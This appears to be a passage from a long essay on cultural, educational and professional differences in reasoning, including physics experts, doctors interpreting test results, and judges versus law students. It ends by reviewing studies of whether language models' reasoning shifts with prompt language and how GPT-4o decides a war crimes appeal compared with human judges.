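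The children also spoke different languages, which might have caused the difference. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, tested this by asking European Americans and Chinese people who also spoke English to pair two words from each set of three. The Chinese participants paired words by relationship more often than the Americans did, in either language. But participants from mainland China and Taiwan did so more in Chinese than in English, while those from Hong Kong and Singapore, where people usually learn English as small children, answered the same way in both. So for some people, reasoning style depends partly on the language of the conversation.

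*Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples* (Wang, 2023) reports a replication of this study with 3,535 people. The difference between cultures may still be small compared with what people share. In *Scope of linguistic influence*, Saalbach and Imai gave Chinese and German speakers a range of tasks and found that categories and relationships both mattered a great deal to both groups, with only minor differences between the groups.

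### Rules, resemblance and logic

*Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues, 2002) reports four experiments in which a rule and an intuition led to different answers. In one, students saw a single flower below two groups of four flowers, one group with all long stems and the other with all short stems. The single flower might have a short stem but otherwise look more like the long-stemmed group.

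When asked which group the flower *belonged to*, European Americans, Asian Americans and East Asians all mostly followed the stem rule. When asked which group it was *most similar to*, European Americans still followed the rule 69% of the time, compared with 46% for Asian Americans and 41% for East Asians. Only 18 students from each cultural group answered the similarity question.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments around the world, included this one, with 7,396 participants. They followed the rule 64% of the time when asked about belonging and 44% when asked about similarity. The wording had a larger effect in countries that were more WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). This reversed the original pattern, in which the wording had made no difference to European Americans. The result casts doubt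 on the idea that Westerners apply a rule whatever the question is. It doesn't cleanly refute the original study, though, because Norenzayan and colleagues had made no prediction about the effect of wording, and the less WEIRD group included much more than East Asia.

Another of the four experiments set logic against plausibility. An argument can be valid and still have an absurd conclusion:

All plant products are healthy. Cigarettes are plant products. So cigarettes are healthy.

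The researchers asked 87 European American and 99 Korean students whether the conclusions of arguments followed logically from their premises. Both groups were more likely to reject a valid argument if its conclusion was implausible, and this effect was stronger among Koreans. For invalid arguments, plausibility influenced the two groups equally. The groups were also about equally accurate on abstract arguments that used letters and unfamiliar words.

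The Korean students could therefore reason logically just as well, and Norenzayan and colleagues think the students would have admitted their mistakes. If so, an AI that copied those mistakes to match the students' habits would violate the students' own standards for reasoning.

The students in that experiment had clear instructions to use logic, but in a separate one, students only rated how convincing each argument was. Koreans found "all birds have ulnar arteries, therefore all eagles do" more convincing than the same argument about penguins, which are less typical birds. European Americans rated the two about equally at first. But after rating ten arguments of the other kind, they favoured the typical examples as much as the Koreans did.

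### Contradiction

In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, Peng and Nisbett (1999) argue that Chinese people tend to look for some truth on both sides of a contradiction, while Americans try to work out which side is right. They asked 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students to analyse a conflict between mothers and daughters over values. The Chinese students found fault on both sides and looked for a compromise in 72% of their responses, compared with 26% for the Americans.

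The same students then chose between arguments for the same conclusion. For example, Galileo argued that heavy objects don't fall faster than light ones, because otherwise a heavy object joined to a light one would have to fall both faster and slower than the heavy one alone. The other argument was that Aristotle had ignored surroundings such as wind and weather. Across four judgements on two topics, the Chinese students preferred the contextual argument 2.22 times on average and the Americans 1.56 times. These 66 students also took part in a third experiment, about proverbs, so the three results are not fully independent.

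In the final experiment, 102 students in Michigan and 136 in Beijing read research findings on topics such as smoking and weight. Some read one finding on each topic, and others read two that seemed to conflict. Americans who read both had more confidence in the more plausible finding than Americans who read it alone. Chinese students who read both had less confidence in the more plausible finding and more in the less plausible one. Peng and Nisbett consider both patterns mistaken. Evidence against a claim shouldn't make it more believable, and a weak claim shouldn't gain support because people also read a stronger one that conflicts with it. An AI that followed either pattern when summarising conflicting medical studies would mislead its user.

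Later evidence is mixed. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, reports that many studies replicated and extended the main finding. But *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015) notes that other researchers had questioned whether the original results replicate and whether they apply outside the laboratory. In *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, Van der Henst found that Japanese and French participants were equally biased towards their own view when someone else contradicted it.

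The largest recent analysis, *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026), combines 139 studies of 23,629 people in 28 countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong ranked highest on accepting contradiction and change (Setionago, 2026, *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change*). But many English-speaking countries scored near the middle and Latin American ones tended to score lower (UC Santa Barbara, *Culture plays key role in people comfortable with contradiction and change*), so a simple East-West division doesn't fit well. The studies also used a questionnaire about whether people see *themselves* as contradictory and changeable, and someone who says she is often happy and sad at once won't necessarily accept two conflicting diagnoses.

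### Character or situation

People can explain someone's behavior by his character or his circumstances. A judge may treat a defendant who missed a court date differently depending on whether she believes he missed it because he is unreliable or because his car broke down.

In *Culture and Cause* (1994), Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared American and Chinese-language newspaper reports about two mass murderers, one a Chinese student and the other an American postal worker. American reporters put more emphasis on the killers' personal traits, and Chinese reporters put more on their circumstances. This was true for both killers, so reporters weren't just making excuses for their own countrymen.

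A related finding did not replicate as well. People who read an essay tend to assume the writer believes it, even if they know someone told him which side to argue. In a 2002 study by Yuri Miyamoto and Shinobu Kitayama, this effect was 2.47 standard deviations among Americans but 0.74 among Japanese participants. (A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically vary.) When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, the effect was 1.81 in WEIRD samples and 1.84 in the others. Japan might still be different, but this result makes it hard to claim that overlooking a person's situation is mainly a Western mistake.

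### Schooling and expertise

Some apparent differences between cultures may come from what people have learned. In 1931, the psychologist Alexander Luria gave simple logic problems to people in rural Uzbekistan. For example, he told them that precious metals don't rust and that gold is a precious metal, then asked whether gold rusts. People who had never been to school often refused to answer, and one person said that "one can speak only of what one has seen." People with some schooling were more willing to accept the premises and draw the conclusion.

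Burnett and Medin (2008), in *Reasoning Across Cultures*, point out that the schooled and unschooled groups also differed in literacy, work and social life, so it's hard to know what caused the difference. They also cite a later study in which unschooled people could reason from unfamiliar premises if the experimenters suggested that the premises described a distant planet, although schooled people still did so more.

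Expertise also affects how people reason. When American university students judge whether two species share a disease, they mostly consider how similar the species are. Tree experts in Chicago instead considered how the disease would spread, and favoured trees that grow over a wide area or catch diseases easily. Burnett and Medin report that American birdwatchers and Itza' Maya farmers in Guatemala both tended to reason about birds in this ecological way. An American birdwatcher may therefore reason about birds more like a Maya farmer than like an American who knows little about birds.

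Culture can still affect how people reason when they are equally knowledgeable. In *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, Douglas Medin, Norbert Ross, Scott Atran and colleagues (2006) compared expert fishermen in Wisconsin who were either European American or Menominee, a Native American people. The Menominee experts were more likely to group fish by habitat, while the European Americans relied more on biological families and on which fish were good to catch. When the researchers asked in quick succession how pairs of species affect each other, the Menominee experts described more relationships. With more time per question, the European Americans described about as many, so they had the same knowledge but took longer to recall it. If cognitive alignment means reasoning as a person would with enough time, this difference in speed gives an AI little reason to treat the two groups differently.

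### How people think one should reason

Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *Which should you use, intuition or logic?*, tested norms directly by asking 76 American and 58 Korean students to rank ten personality traits by their importance for success, both at work and with family and friends. On average, Koreans ranked "intuitive" above "logical" (6.20 against 7.10, where 1 is the most important). Americans ranked "logical" slightly higher (6.18 against 6.49), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Neither group considered either trait especially important, as all four averages were on the less important side of the midpoint, 5.5.

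The differences within each country were large. Women favoured intuition over logic more than men did, and this gap was nearly as big as the one between Koreans and Americans. Students in both countries also thought intuition mattered more with family and friends than at work.

In the second experiment, 80 Canadian students judged a decision. In one version, a bank's rules require a manager to hire the candidate with the stronger record, but the manager feels that the other would be better. Some students read that the manager followed the feeling, and others read that the manager followed the rule. The 33 students of East Asian background, who didn't speak English at home, considered the manager more reasonable, wise and competent when the manager followed the feeling than when the manager followed the rule. The 47 students of European background showed no reliable preference.

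This is the best evidence here that reasoning *norms* differ between cultures, but it's limited. The samples were small, and all the participants were students. Gender made no difference in the second experiment, which suggests that some of the patterns aren't stable. The results also don't support the stereotype that Westerners insist on rules. And students who admire a manager's intuition may not want a medical AI to rely on intuition.

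Some other norms seem to be widely shared. Suppose a woman reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Most philosophers say she doesn't know what time it is, because she was just lucky. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that East Asian students were much more likely than Western ones to credit people with knowledge in a case of this kind. Later researchers failed to replicate this. Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017), in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, tested such cases in 23 countries and 17 languages and found that people broadly share the philosophers' judgement. So people who disagree about hunches may still agree that a lucky guess isn't knowledge, and an AI that was right by luck would fail a standard that most of its users hold.

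### Who the studies leave out

*WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons* analyses almost 1.5 million scientific abstracts and 60 large cross-cultural projects. It finds that when psychologists look beyond WEIRD countries, they disproportionately study Confucian societies in East Asia, then often draw conclusions about non-Western people in general. Pacific Island, Caribbean, Middle African and Central Asian societies are almost absent from this research. Uwe Peters and Mary Carman have found a similar bias towards Western participants in research on AI explanations. A designer who wants to adapt a chatbot to users in Kinshasa or Tashkent therefore has very little evidence to work from, and shouldn't assume that results from Beijing apply there.

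### Guessing one person's style

Even a real difference between two countries may be a poor guide to any one person. In Buchtel and Norenzayan's ranking experiment, subtracting each student's rank for "intuitive" from their rank for "logical" gives a score that is positive when the student values intuition more. The average score is +0.90 for Koreans and −0.31 for Americans, a gap of 1.21 ranks. But the reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 2.2 ranks within each country, so the gap is only about 0.55 standard deviations.

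Now suppose that a chatbot knows only a user's nationality. It guesses that every Korean is above the midpoint between the two averages and every American is below it. If the scores in both countries follow bell curves with the same spread, the share of people it misjudges is

Φ(−gap ÷ 2) = Φ(−0.27) ≈ 39%

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The chatbot would be wrong about 39 of every 100 users, when flipping a coin would make it wrong about 50.

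Guesses about how a person reasons based on their group are often wrong, even when the groups differ more. Peng and Nisbett's experiment on arguments found a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations, which gives an error rate of 38%. Their most striking result came from the mother–daughter conflict, where guessing that every Chinese student and no American student would compromise was wrong about 27% of the time. An error rate of 10% would require a gap of about 2.6 standard deviations.

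The true error rates could be higher or lower. Published effects often shrink when other researchers repeat the work. Across the findings that Klein and colleagues retested, the median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15. A gap of 0.15 would make the chatbot wrong 47% of the time. But one short test is a noisy measure of a person's style, and noise makes two groups look more alike than they are. Peng and Nisbett also suspect that their Chinese participants, as students, had more exposure to Western thinking than most Chinese people, so the differences between whole populations may be larger.

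Nationality is a weak clue to the kind of answer a user wants, and a chatbot usually has better ones, such as the wording of the question. In Klein and colleagues' version of the flower experiment, changing the question from "belongs to" to "most similar to" shifted people's answers by 0.86 standard deviations, more than the gap between Koreans and Americans in the ranking experiment, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. A patient who asks "do I meet the criteria?" tells the chatbot a lot about the kind of answer she wants, wherever she comes from. If a user's wording doesn't make this clear, the chatbot can ask.

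## Studies comparing professionals with the people they serve or judge

A user's job may predict the kind of explanation she wants better than her nationality does. A cardiologist and her patient can share a country, a language and a level of schooling and still want different accounts of the same scan. How an AI should respond depends on why they differ. If the patient has a different goal, the AI should answer a different question for her. If she lacks a fact, the AI should supply it. If they still disagree once they share a goal and the facts, their reasoning norms differ, and somebody has to choose between those norms.

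### Experts and beginners

In the classic experiment on expertise, *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. Both groups sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems that the same law would solve, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects and diagrams looked nothing alike.

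The undergraduates sorted consistently, making nearly the same groups when they sorted a second time. They made about as many groups as the doctoral students did (8.6 on average, against 8.4). The doctoral students at first took longer per problem, 45 seconds against 30.

Chi and colleagues then wrote new problems whose appearance did not indicate the physical law needed to solve them. One undergraduate filed two problems under "Conservation of Energy" because their wording mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. He had the same goal as the experts, since the instructions told everyone to sort by method of solution, but he didn't know enough physics. He would presumably have accepted the correction. A tutoring program that matched his reasoning style by grouping problems as he did would help keep him a beginner.

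The original groups were tiny, and the study probably overstated the difference between them. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, Mason and Singh repeated the exercise with three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. Ability varied widely, and many students in the calculus-based course sorted the problems as well as graduate students did. The label "beginner" is therefore also only a rough guide to how one person reasons.

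According to the argumentative theory of reasoning, people reason mainly to find arguments that will persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others give them. They therefore tend to look for support for what they already think, and experts know far more places to find it. The theory predicts that in fields where good arguments are scarce, experts will become overconfident and disagree more with one another. It also predicts that experts will benefit especially from discussion with colleagues who really disagree with them.

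This complicates the case for cognitive alignment. Keswani and colleagues expect people to spot mistakes more easily in familiar reasoning, but a physician who already favours a diagnosis may not look hard for mistakes in a familiar argument for it. An AI that reasons exactly as she does also can't disagree with her as a colleague might.

### What doctors and patients want explained

Experienced doctors seem to store much of what they know about diseases as *illness scripts*, which are patterns linking a disease's causes, signs and usual course. Paul Feltovich, one of the authors of the physics study, described them with Howard Barrows in 1984. A script for heart failure might contain:

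- **enabling conditions**, or who tends to get it: people with an earlier heart attack or years of high blood pressure;
- **the fault**, or what has gone wrong: the heart pumps too weakly, so fluid backs up into the lungs;
- **consequences**: breathlessness when lying flat, swollen ankles, and a gradual decline.

A medical student may have to work out from physiology why a weak heart would make someone breathless, while an experienced doctor recognises the pattern, often from enabling conditions (facts about the patient's background that make a disease more likely). In a 1987 experiment, Hobus and colleagues showed family doctors and recent graduates a patient's photograph, a few lines of medical history and a complaint. The experienced doctors guessed the diagnosis correctly more often and remembered more about the patient's background.

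A doctor therefore needs to be told only which illness script fits and which finding counts against the nearest alternative, such as pneumonia. Most patients would learn almost nothing from the same short explanation, because they have no script to fit the findings into.

Patients have their own theories about their illnesses, which the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman called *explanatory models*. These are a person's beliefs about what caused her illness, why it started when it did, what it does to her body, how long it will last and how someone should treat it. In *Culture, Illness, and Care* (1978), Kleinman, Leon Eisenberg and Byron Good advised doctors to ask patients about these beliefs directly, and suggested also asking what problems the illness had caused and what the patient feared most.

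One of their cases was a 60-year-old woman recovering from heart failure in a Boston hospital. She kept making herself vomit and urinating in her bed, and got angry when the staff told her to stop. They called in a psychiatrist, who asked her why she was doing it. She was the wife and daughter of plumbers, and her doctors had told her she had "water in the lungs". She believed that two pipes led out of the chest, one to the mouth and one to the urethra, so she was trying to drain the water through both. She pointed out that her water pills worked the same way. When the staff explained the anatomy with diagrams, she stopped.

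She was reasoning the same way as the staff, although her behaviour looked irrational to them. She shared their goal, had a mechanism in mind and had evidence from the pills, and her only mistake was about the anatomy. An AI that classified her as someone who thinks in stories or folk beliefs, and adapted its style to match, might never have mentioned the anatomy.

Kleinman's other questions are mostly about goals. A patient who is afraid of dying in her sleep wants to know whether she can safely lie down, and even a detailed explanation of how well her heart pumps won't answer that question. A doctor explaining the same case to a colleague has no reason to address it.

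### What a positive test means

A professional's usual way of reasoning can also be the worse one. Suppose doctors screen a population for a disease that 1% of people have. The test detects 90% of those who have the disease and gives a false alarm for 9% of those who don't. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have the disease?

Many people answer 90%. That is the share of ill people who test positive, but the question asks for the share of people testing positive who are ill. With percentages, the calculation requires Bayes' rule:

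(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 9%

With counts, it hardly requires a rule at all. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, about 89 also test positive. That makes 98 positive tests, and 9 of those people are ill:

9 ÷ (9 + 89) ≈ 9%

The counts contain the same information, but with the multiplication already done. They also make it hard to overlook how rare the disease is.

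*Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, describes giving 160 gynaecologists the percentage version as a question about breast cancer. Only 21% picked the right answer from four options, slightly fewer than would be expected from guessing, and 60% put the woman's chance of cancer at 81% or 90%. After a training session that taught them to turn percentages into counts, 87% got it right. There was no control group, and the doctors were retested just after the session, so the result is weak evidence of what they did in their clinics a year later.

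Experiments that vary how numbers are presented provide better evidence. In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave diagnostic problems to 48 physicians, who solved 10% of them when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as counts. Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage (2013) tested 81 doctors and 81 patients. Counts helped both groups, and adding a picture helped further. The doctors did better than the patients, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for each person's skill with numbers.

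The doctors who answered 90% wanted the right answer, and most of them could find it after a short lesson. They lacked knowledge and skill rather than holding a different standard of evidence, and most patients lack the same knowledge and skill. If an AI gave a gynaecologist percentages because her journals and colleagues use them, it would match her habit but probably mislead her.

Counts help, but people still usually get such problems wrong. In a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, they solved 24% with counts and 4% with percentages. An AI can do the arithmetic itself, so it may as well state the 9% and offer the counts as a way to check it.

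### Judges and law students

In law, the right answer is harder to identify. Lawyers call judging *formalist* if the judge decides only by rules and precedent, and *realist* if the parties' circumstances and merits also influence her decision. Judges' written opinions tend to sound formalist. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) tested whether judges' decisions are formalist too.

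In one study, 32 US federal judges had just under an hour to decide an appeal at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent weapons, fuel and officers to an allied army, knowing that it was murdering civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. His help was not "specifically directed" at the crimes, and the only question on appeal was whether the offence requires this.

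Spamann and Klöhn randomly assigned each judge one of two defendants and one of two earlier decisions by the same appeals court. One defendant was Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later helped to run a reconciliation commission. The other was Borislav Vuković, a Serb nationalist who had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. These differences have no bearing on whether either man aided a crime. One decision required specific direction, and the other rejected that requirement. Neither was a very strong precedent, because the first mentioned the requirement in passing while defining a different offence, and the second concerned an officer who had helped members of his own army.

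Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* lists all the judges' decisions, which depended more on the defendant than on the precedent. Law professors had predicted the opposite. Judges upheld the conviction in 13 of 15 cases when the defendant was Vuković and in 7 of 17 when he was Horvat, a gap of about 45 percentage points. They upheld it in 11 of 18 cases when the precedent favoured conviction and in 9 of 14 when it favoured acquittal, which is no real difference. Three judges voted to reverse but wrote reasons for upholding, so they seem to have entered the wrong decision. Correcting those votes reduces the gap between the defendants to about 40 points.

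The judges' written reasons were about precedent, the statute and policy. One judge mentioned Horvat's remorse, but only to dismiss it. Even so, the defendant may have affected how persuasive the precedent seemed. Eleven judges discussed the decision that favoured conviction. All five whose defendant was Vuković followed it, while three of the six whose defendant was Horvat found reasons not to follow it. The sample is much too small to prove anything, but the result is consistent with the worry that people can reach a verdict first and find legal reasons for it afterwards.

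Law students did the reverse. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The precedent strongly affected the students' decisions and the defendant didn't. The students also read the documents in a different pattern and wrote different kinds of reasons. (GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sided with the students when Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave it the same case.)

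The students may not have been more principled than the judges. A precedent that mentions a rule in passing doesn't bind anyone, so a judge who sets it aside may be reading it correctly. The students may have relied on a surface feature of the case, like the physics undergraduate who saw the word "energy" and applied the law of conservation of energy. But the judges' decisions followed the defendant's character, which is also a surface feature.

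The effect of sympathy may also be much smaller than 45 points. *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports on 299 judges in seven countries who decided the same appeal. Across all the judges, including the Americans, the gap between the defendants was 9 points. The gap between precedents was 5 or 6 points, even though some judges outside the United States got a much stronger precedent for acquittal, with exactly the same facts. All these gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

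The seven-country study also tested an old belief that judges in common law countries, such as India and the United States, think differently from those in civil law countries, such as France and Germany. Computers recorded which document each judge had open at each moment. Reading patterns differed between countries, but whether a country used common or civil law didn't explain the differences. American and Indian judges were especially unlike each other.

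In *Law Matters – Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), 61 federal judges decided a case about a car accident. Sympathy had no detectable effect on their decisions and the law had little, so it is unclear what did affect them. Judges can also ignore some things that other people can't. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues found in *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* (2016) that 253 judges were as divided as the public on issues such as climate change and legalising marijuana. When both groups interpreted statutes, only the public's answers followed these divisions.

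An AI for the judge in the bail case could therefore match either judges' decisions or their written reasons. If it learned from American judges' decisions in the war crimes appeal, it would be harsher on hateful defendants when deciding guilt than if it learned from their written reasons. The written reasons are probably closer to the norm that judges accept. A defendant's character can properly affect his sentence, but a judge who convicted a man of aiding murder because he was unpleasant would find that hard to defend in public. However, nobody asked these judges whether they would stand by the influence of the defendant's character once they knew about it, and some realists might.

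### What defendants look for

A defendant reading those written reasons would not know that his likeability had mattered. He might care a great deal, because people who deal with courts want more than a good result. They also want what the psychologist Tom Tyler calls *procedural justice*, meaning fairness in how an authority reaches its decision and treats people along the way. Four things seem to matter most: a chance to tell one's side, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment, and signs that the authority is sincerely trying to do right.

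For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts during that year, views of the authorities depended more on whether the process had seemed fair than on whether they had got what they wanted. These encounters were often minor, such as traffic stops, but Jonathan Casper, Tyler and Bonnie Fisher (1988) found that fairness also affected how satisfied felony defendants were, even when their sentences were severe.

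Most of this evidence is from surveys, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Someone who already trusts the courts may remember the same hearing as fairer than someone who doesn't. The evidence also weakens the worry that, if the people being judged had a say over reasoning norms, a defendant would reject any reasoning that kept him in jail, because many defendants can apparently distinguish a fair process from a result they like.

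Judges and defendants seem to mostly agree about norms. Judges believe in neutrality and in hearing both sides. They differ from defendants mainly in their goals. The judge needs a decision that will survive an appeal, while the defendant also wants to know that someone listened to him. An explanation for him should address what he said, including any excuse the court rejected.

However, people can feel that a process is fair when it isn't. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only after hearing that the decision was final, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the process fairest, but those who spoke afterward still rated it fairer than did those who never spoke. A bail system could exploit this by asking for a defendant's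 side of the story and then ignoring it. The defendant would be more satisfied but no better off, so designers can't rely on fairness ratings alone.

### Agreement about what is reasonable

The law often requires what is *reasonable*, which avoids a choice between professional and lay norms. A driver must take reasonable care, and a landlord must give reasonable notice. This works only if people mean roughly the same thing by the word.

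Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, asked 2,351 people in ten countries to estimate 33 quantities, such as how many minutes late a doctor is for an appointment. Each person estimated either the average, the ideal or the legally reasonable amount. In Brazil, the median answers for the doctor's delay were 27.5 minutes for the average, 15 for the reasonable and 10 for the ideal. In Lithuania they were 10, 5 and 1. In both countries, the reasonable delay was between the average and the ideal.

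This pattern held for at least 85% of the questions in every country except India, where it held for 30%, about what chance would produce. The Indian data were also odd in other ways, such as an "ideal" share of schoolchildren who suffer bullying that was higher than the average share, so something may have gone wrong with the survey there. Tobia and colleagues also counted ties as successes, as when American answers about a landlord's notice were 24 hours for all three. Without ties, the pattern still held for most questions in eight of the ten countries, but for just under half in Lithuania and for none in India.

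Training in law didn't remove the pattern, which held for 85% of questions among 53 Polish legal experts and 97% among other Poles. Tobia and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 600 American law professors, in which 84% accepted that what is customary should inform judgements of reasonableness and 70% accepted that what is good or fair should. Most therefore combined the two, much as lay people do.

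People who share a concept of the reasonable person still adapt it to the individual being judged. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg asked Americans about fictional defendants, including Nadia, a woman who shot her violent husband as he attacked her. When participants imagined a reasonable person in a defendant's position, they kept 59% of the defendant's features and changed only 6%. Nearly all of the changes were to things the defendant had done, and in Nadia's case the main one was that she hadn't sought help after an earlier trip to the emergency room. Participants were also more willing to include a trait in the standard if it was relevant to what happened.

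One group clearly did use a different norm. In law and economics, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an injury without it and L the cost of that injury. Suppose a shop could fit a €100 handrail, and without it there is a 1% chance of a fall that would cost €20,000. The expected harm is €200, so the shop is negligent if it doesn't fit the rail, even if no other shop has one.

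Christopher Jaeger tested whether ordinary people judge negligence by weighing the costs and benefits of a precaution, in an experiment that Tobia and colleagues describe. He told 99 Americans whether a precaution was worth its cost, and whether 10% or 90% of other people would have taken it. The share of people who would have taken the precaution affected their judgements of negligence, but its costs and benefits didn't. When he gave the same materials to a small class of doctoral students in law and economics, nearly all of them judged by costs and benefits.

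Both groups had the same facts about the accident and the same task, so more information or a clearer question wouldn't obviously make them agree. An AI advising on negligence would have to pick a standard, and if it matched each user's, it would give the economist and the shop's injured customer different verdicts on the same handrail. In an American court, however, the judge tells jurors what standard to apply, and the usual instructions refer to ordinary care and a reasonably careful person, and almost never to the formula.

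## Tests of whose reasoning current AI models resemble

To find out whose reasoning a language model resembles by default, researchers give it tasks that psychologists and legal scholars first gave to people. An early example is *Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites it as one of several studies showing evidence that models tend to reflect WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) cultural assumptions. Tests on newer models have had more mixed results.

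### Prompts in Chinese and English

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT questionnaires and puzzles from cultural psychology in Chinese and in English, and collected 100 responses per measure in each language. In the reasoning tasks, the model had to say whether someone's behaviour came from his personality or his situation, evaluate arguments that set logic against intuition, and estimate how likely things were to change. Its answers were more holistic in Chinese and more analytic in English. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern.

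The language also affected the model's advice. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT helped an insurance company choose between two slogans. GPT leaned towards the one about "your future" when prompted in English and the one about "your family's future" when prompted in Chinese. If such effects are common, chatbots already adapt their reasoning to their users, although nobody decided that they should. A bilingual patient could get different advice about the same mole depending on which language she typed in.

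Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, doubt that the effect is stable. One of their objections is that Lu and colleagues used very few questions, with only four arguments in the logic task. A hundred responses to the same argument show precisely how a model answers that argument, but not how it would answer others. If one of the four sounded more natural in Chinese, repeating it would make an effect of the translation look like a reliable difference in reasoning.

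Sun and Wang therefore wrote 30 to 60 new items for each of four experiments and gave them to eight models, including versions of GPT, ERNIE, Claude and Gemini. Language had no overall effect in any experiment, and in the logic experiment it had no significant effect on any single model.

This is weaker evidence against Lu and colleagues' findings than it seems. GPT, the model they studied most, answered differently in the two languages in two of the four experiments. In the experiment on personality and situation, Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an average Chinese person, whichever language the prompt was in. Lu and colleagues had already found that such an instruction makes a model's English answers look more Chinese, so it could easily have hidden the difference Sun and Wang were testing for. Sun and Wang also required the models to give reasons, which may have discouraged intuitive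 answers.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tried to separate the effect of language from that of where a model was developed. The team included Kaiping Peng, who ran the experiments on contradiction with Nisbett. They gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 the same tasks in both languages, with 100 runs for each combination. One task was a version of the pairing task, with sets of three such as a seagull, the sky and a dog.

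If models inherited their developers' culture, ERNIE should have paired more things by relationship, as Chinese people tend to, but GPT-4o did so instead. Language seemed to make no difference, because the average score was 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. But each of those averages combines the two models. The other averages that Hu and colleagues report make it possible to work out all four scores, where a higher score means more pairing by relationship:

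| | Chinese prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| Average | 7.10 | 7.04 |

The prompt's language considerably affected both models, but in opposite directions. GPT-4o changed as Lu and colleagues would predict, and ERNIE did the reverse. These results make it hard to argue that Chinese prompts lead models in general to think in a Chinese way.

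In the task about explaining someone's behaviour, language shifted the models' answers in the same direction as it shifts people's, but only slightly. On a seven-point scale, the models rated collective causes at 3.05 in Chinese and 2.93 in English. The difference is statistically significant mainly because repeated runs of the same model vary so little. For the same reason, effect sizes from these studies aren't comparable with those from studies of people, which measure a difference relative to the variation between individuals.

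Some apparent differences in reasoning may just be differences in grammar. Sabir, Gasper and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, had models describe photographs, and counted a description as holistic if it began with the background and analytic if it began with the main object. In a set of 5,000 photographs, about 29% of GPT-4o's Japanese descriptions were holistic, compared with 20% of its English ones. But when Sabir and colleagues machine-translated people's English captions into Japanese, the holistic share rose from 12.3% to 27.5%, the same as for captions that people had written in Japanese. Translation can't change what the writer noticed, so the measure mostly reflected word order.

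### GPT, judges and law students

When Spamann and Klöhn gave the war crimes appeal to American judges, the defendant's character affected the judges' decisions more than the precedent did. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same four combinations of defendant and precedent. Like the law students' decisions, its decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant was. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, and the various prompts they tried did not make it act more like a human judge.

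Eric Posner offered an explanation in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He suggested that models learn about judging from the "official story" in judges' published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences decisions. This fits the original experiment, where the judges' written reasons hardly mentioned the defendant's character. A model trained on thousands of such opinions would have little opportunity to learn that it matters whether a judge likes the defendant.

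However, the evidence that GPT-4o follows precedent is stronger than the evidence that it differs from judges. The human comparison comes from about 30 people, and sympathy had a much weaker effect in the larger study of seven countries.

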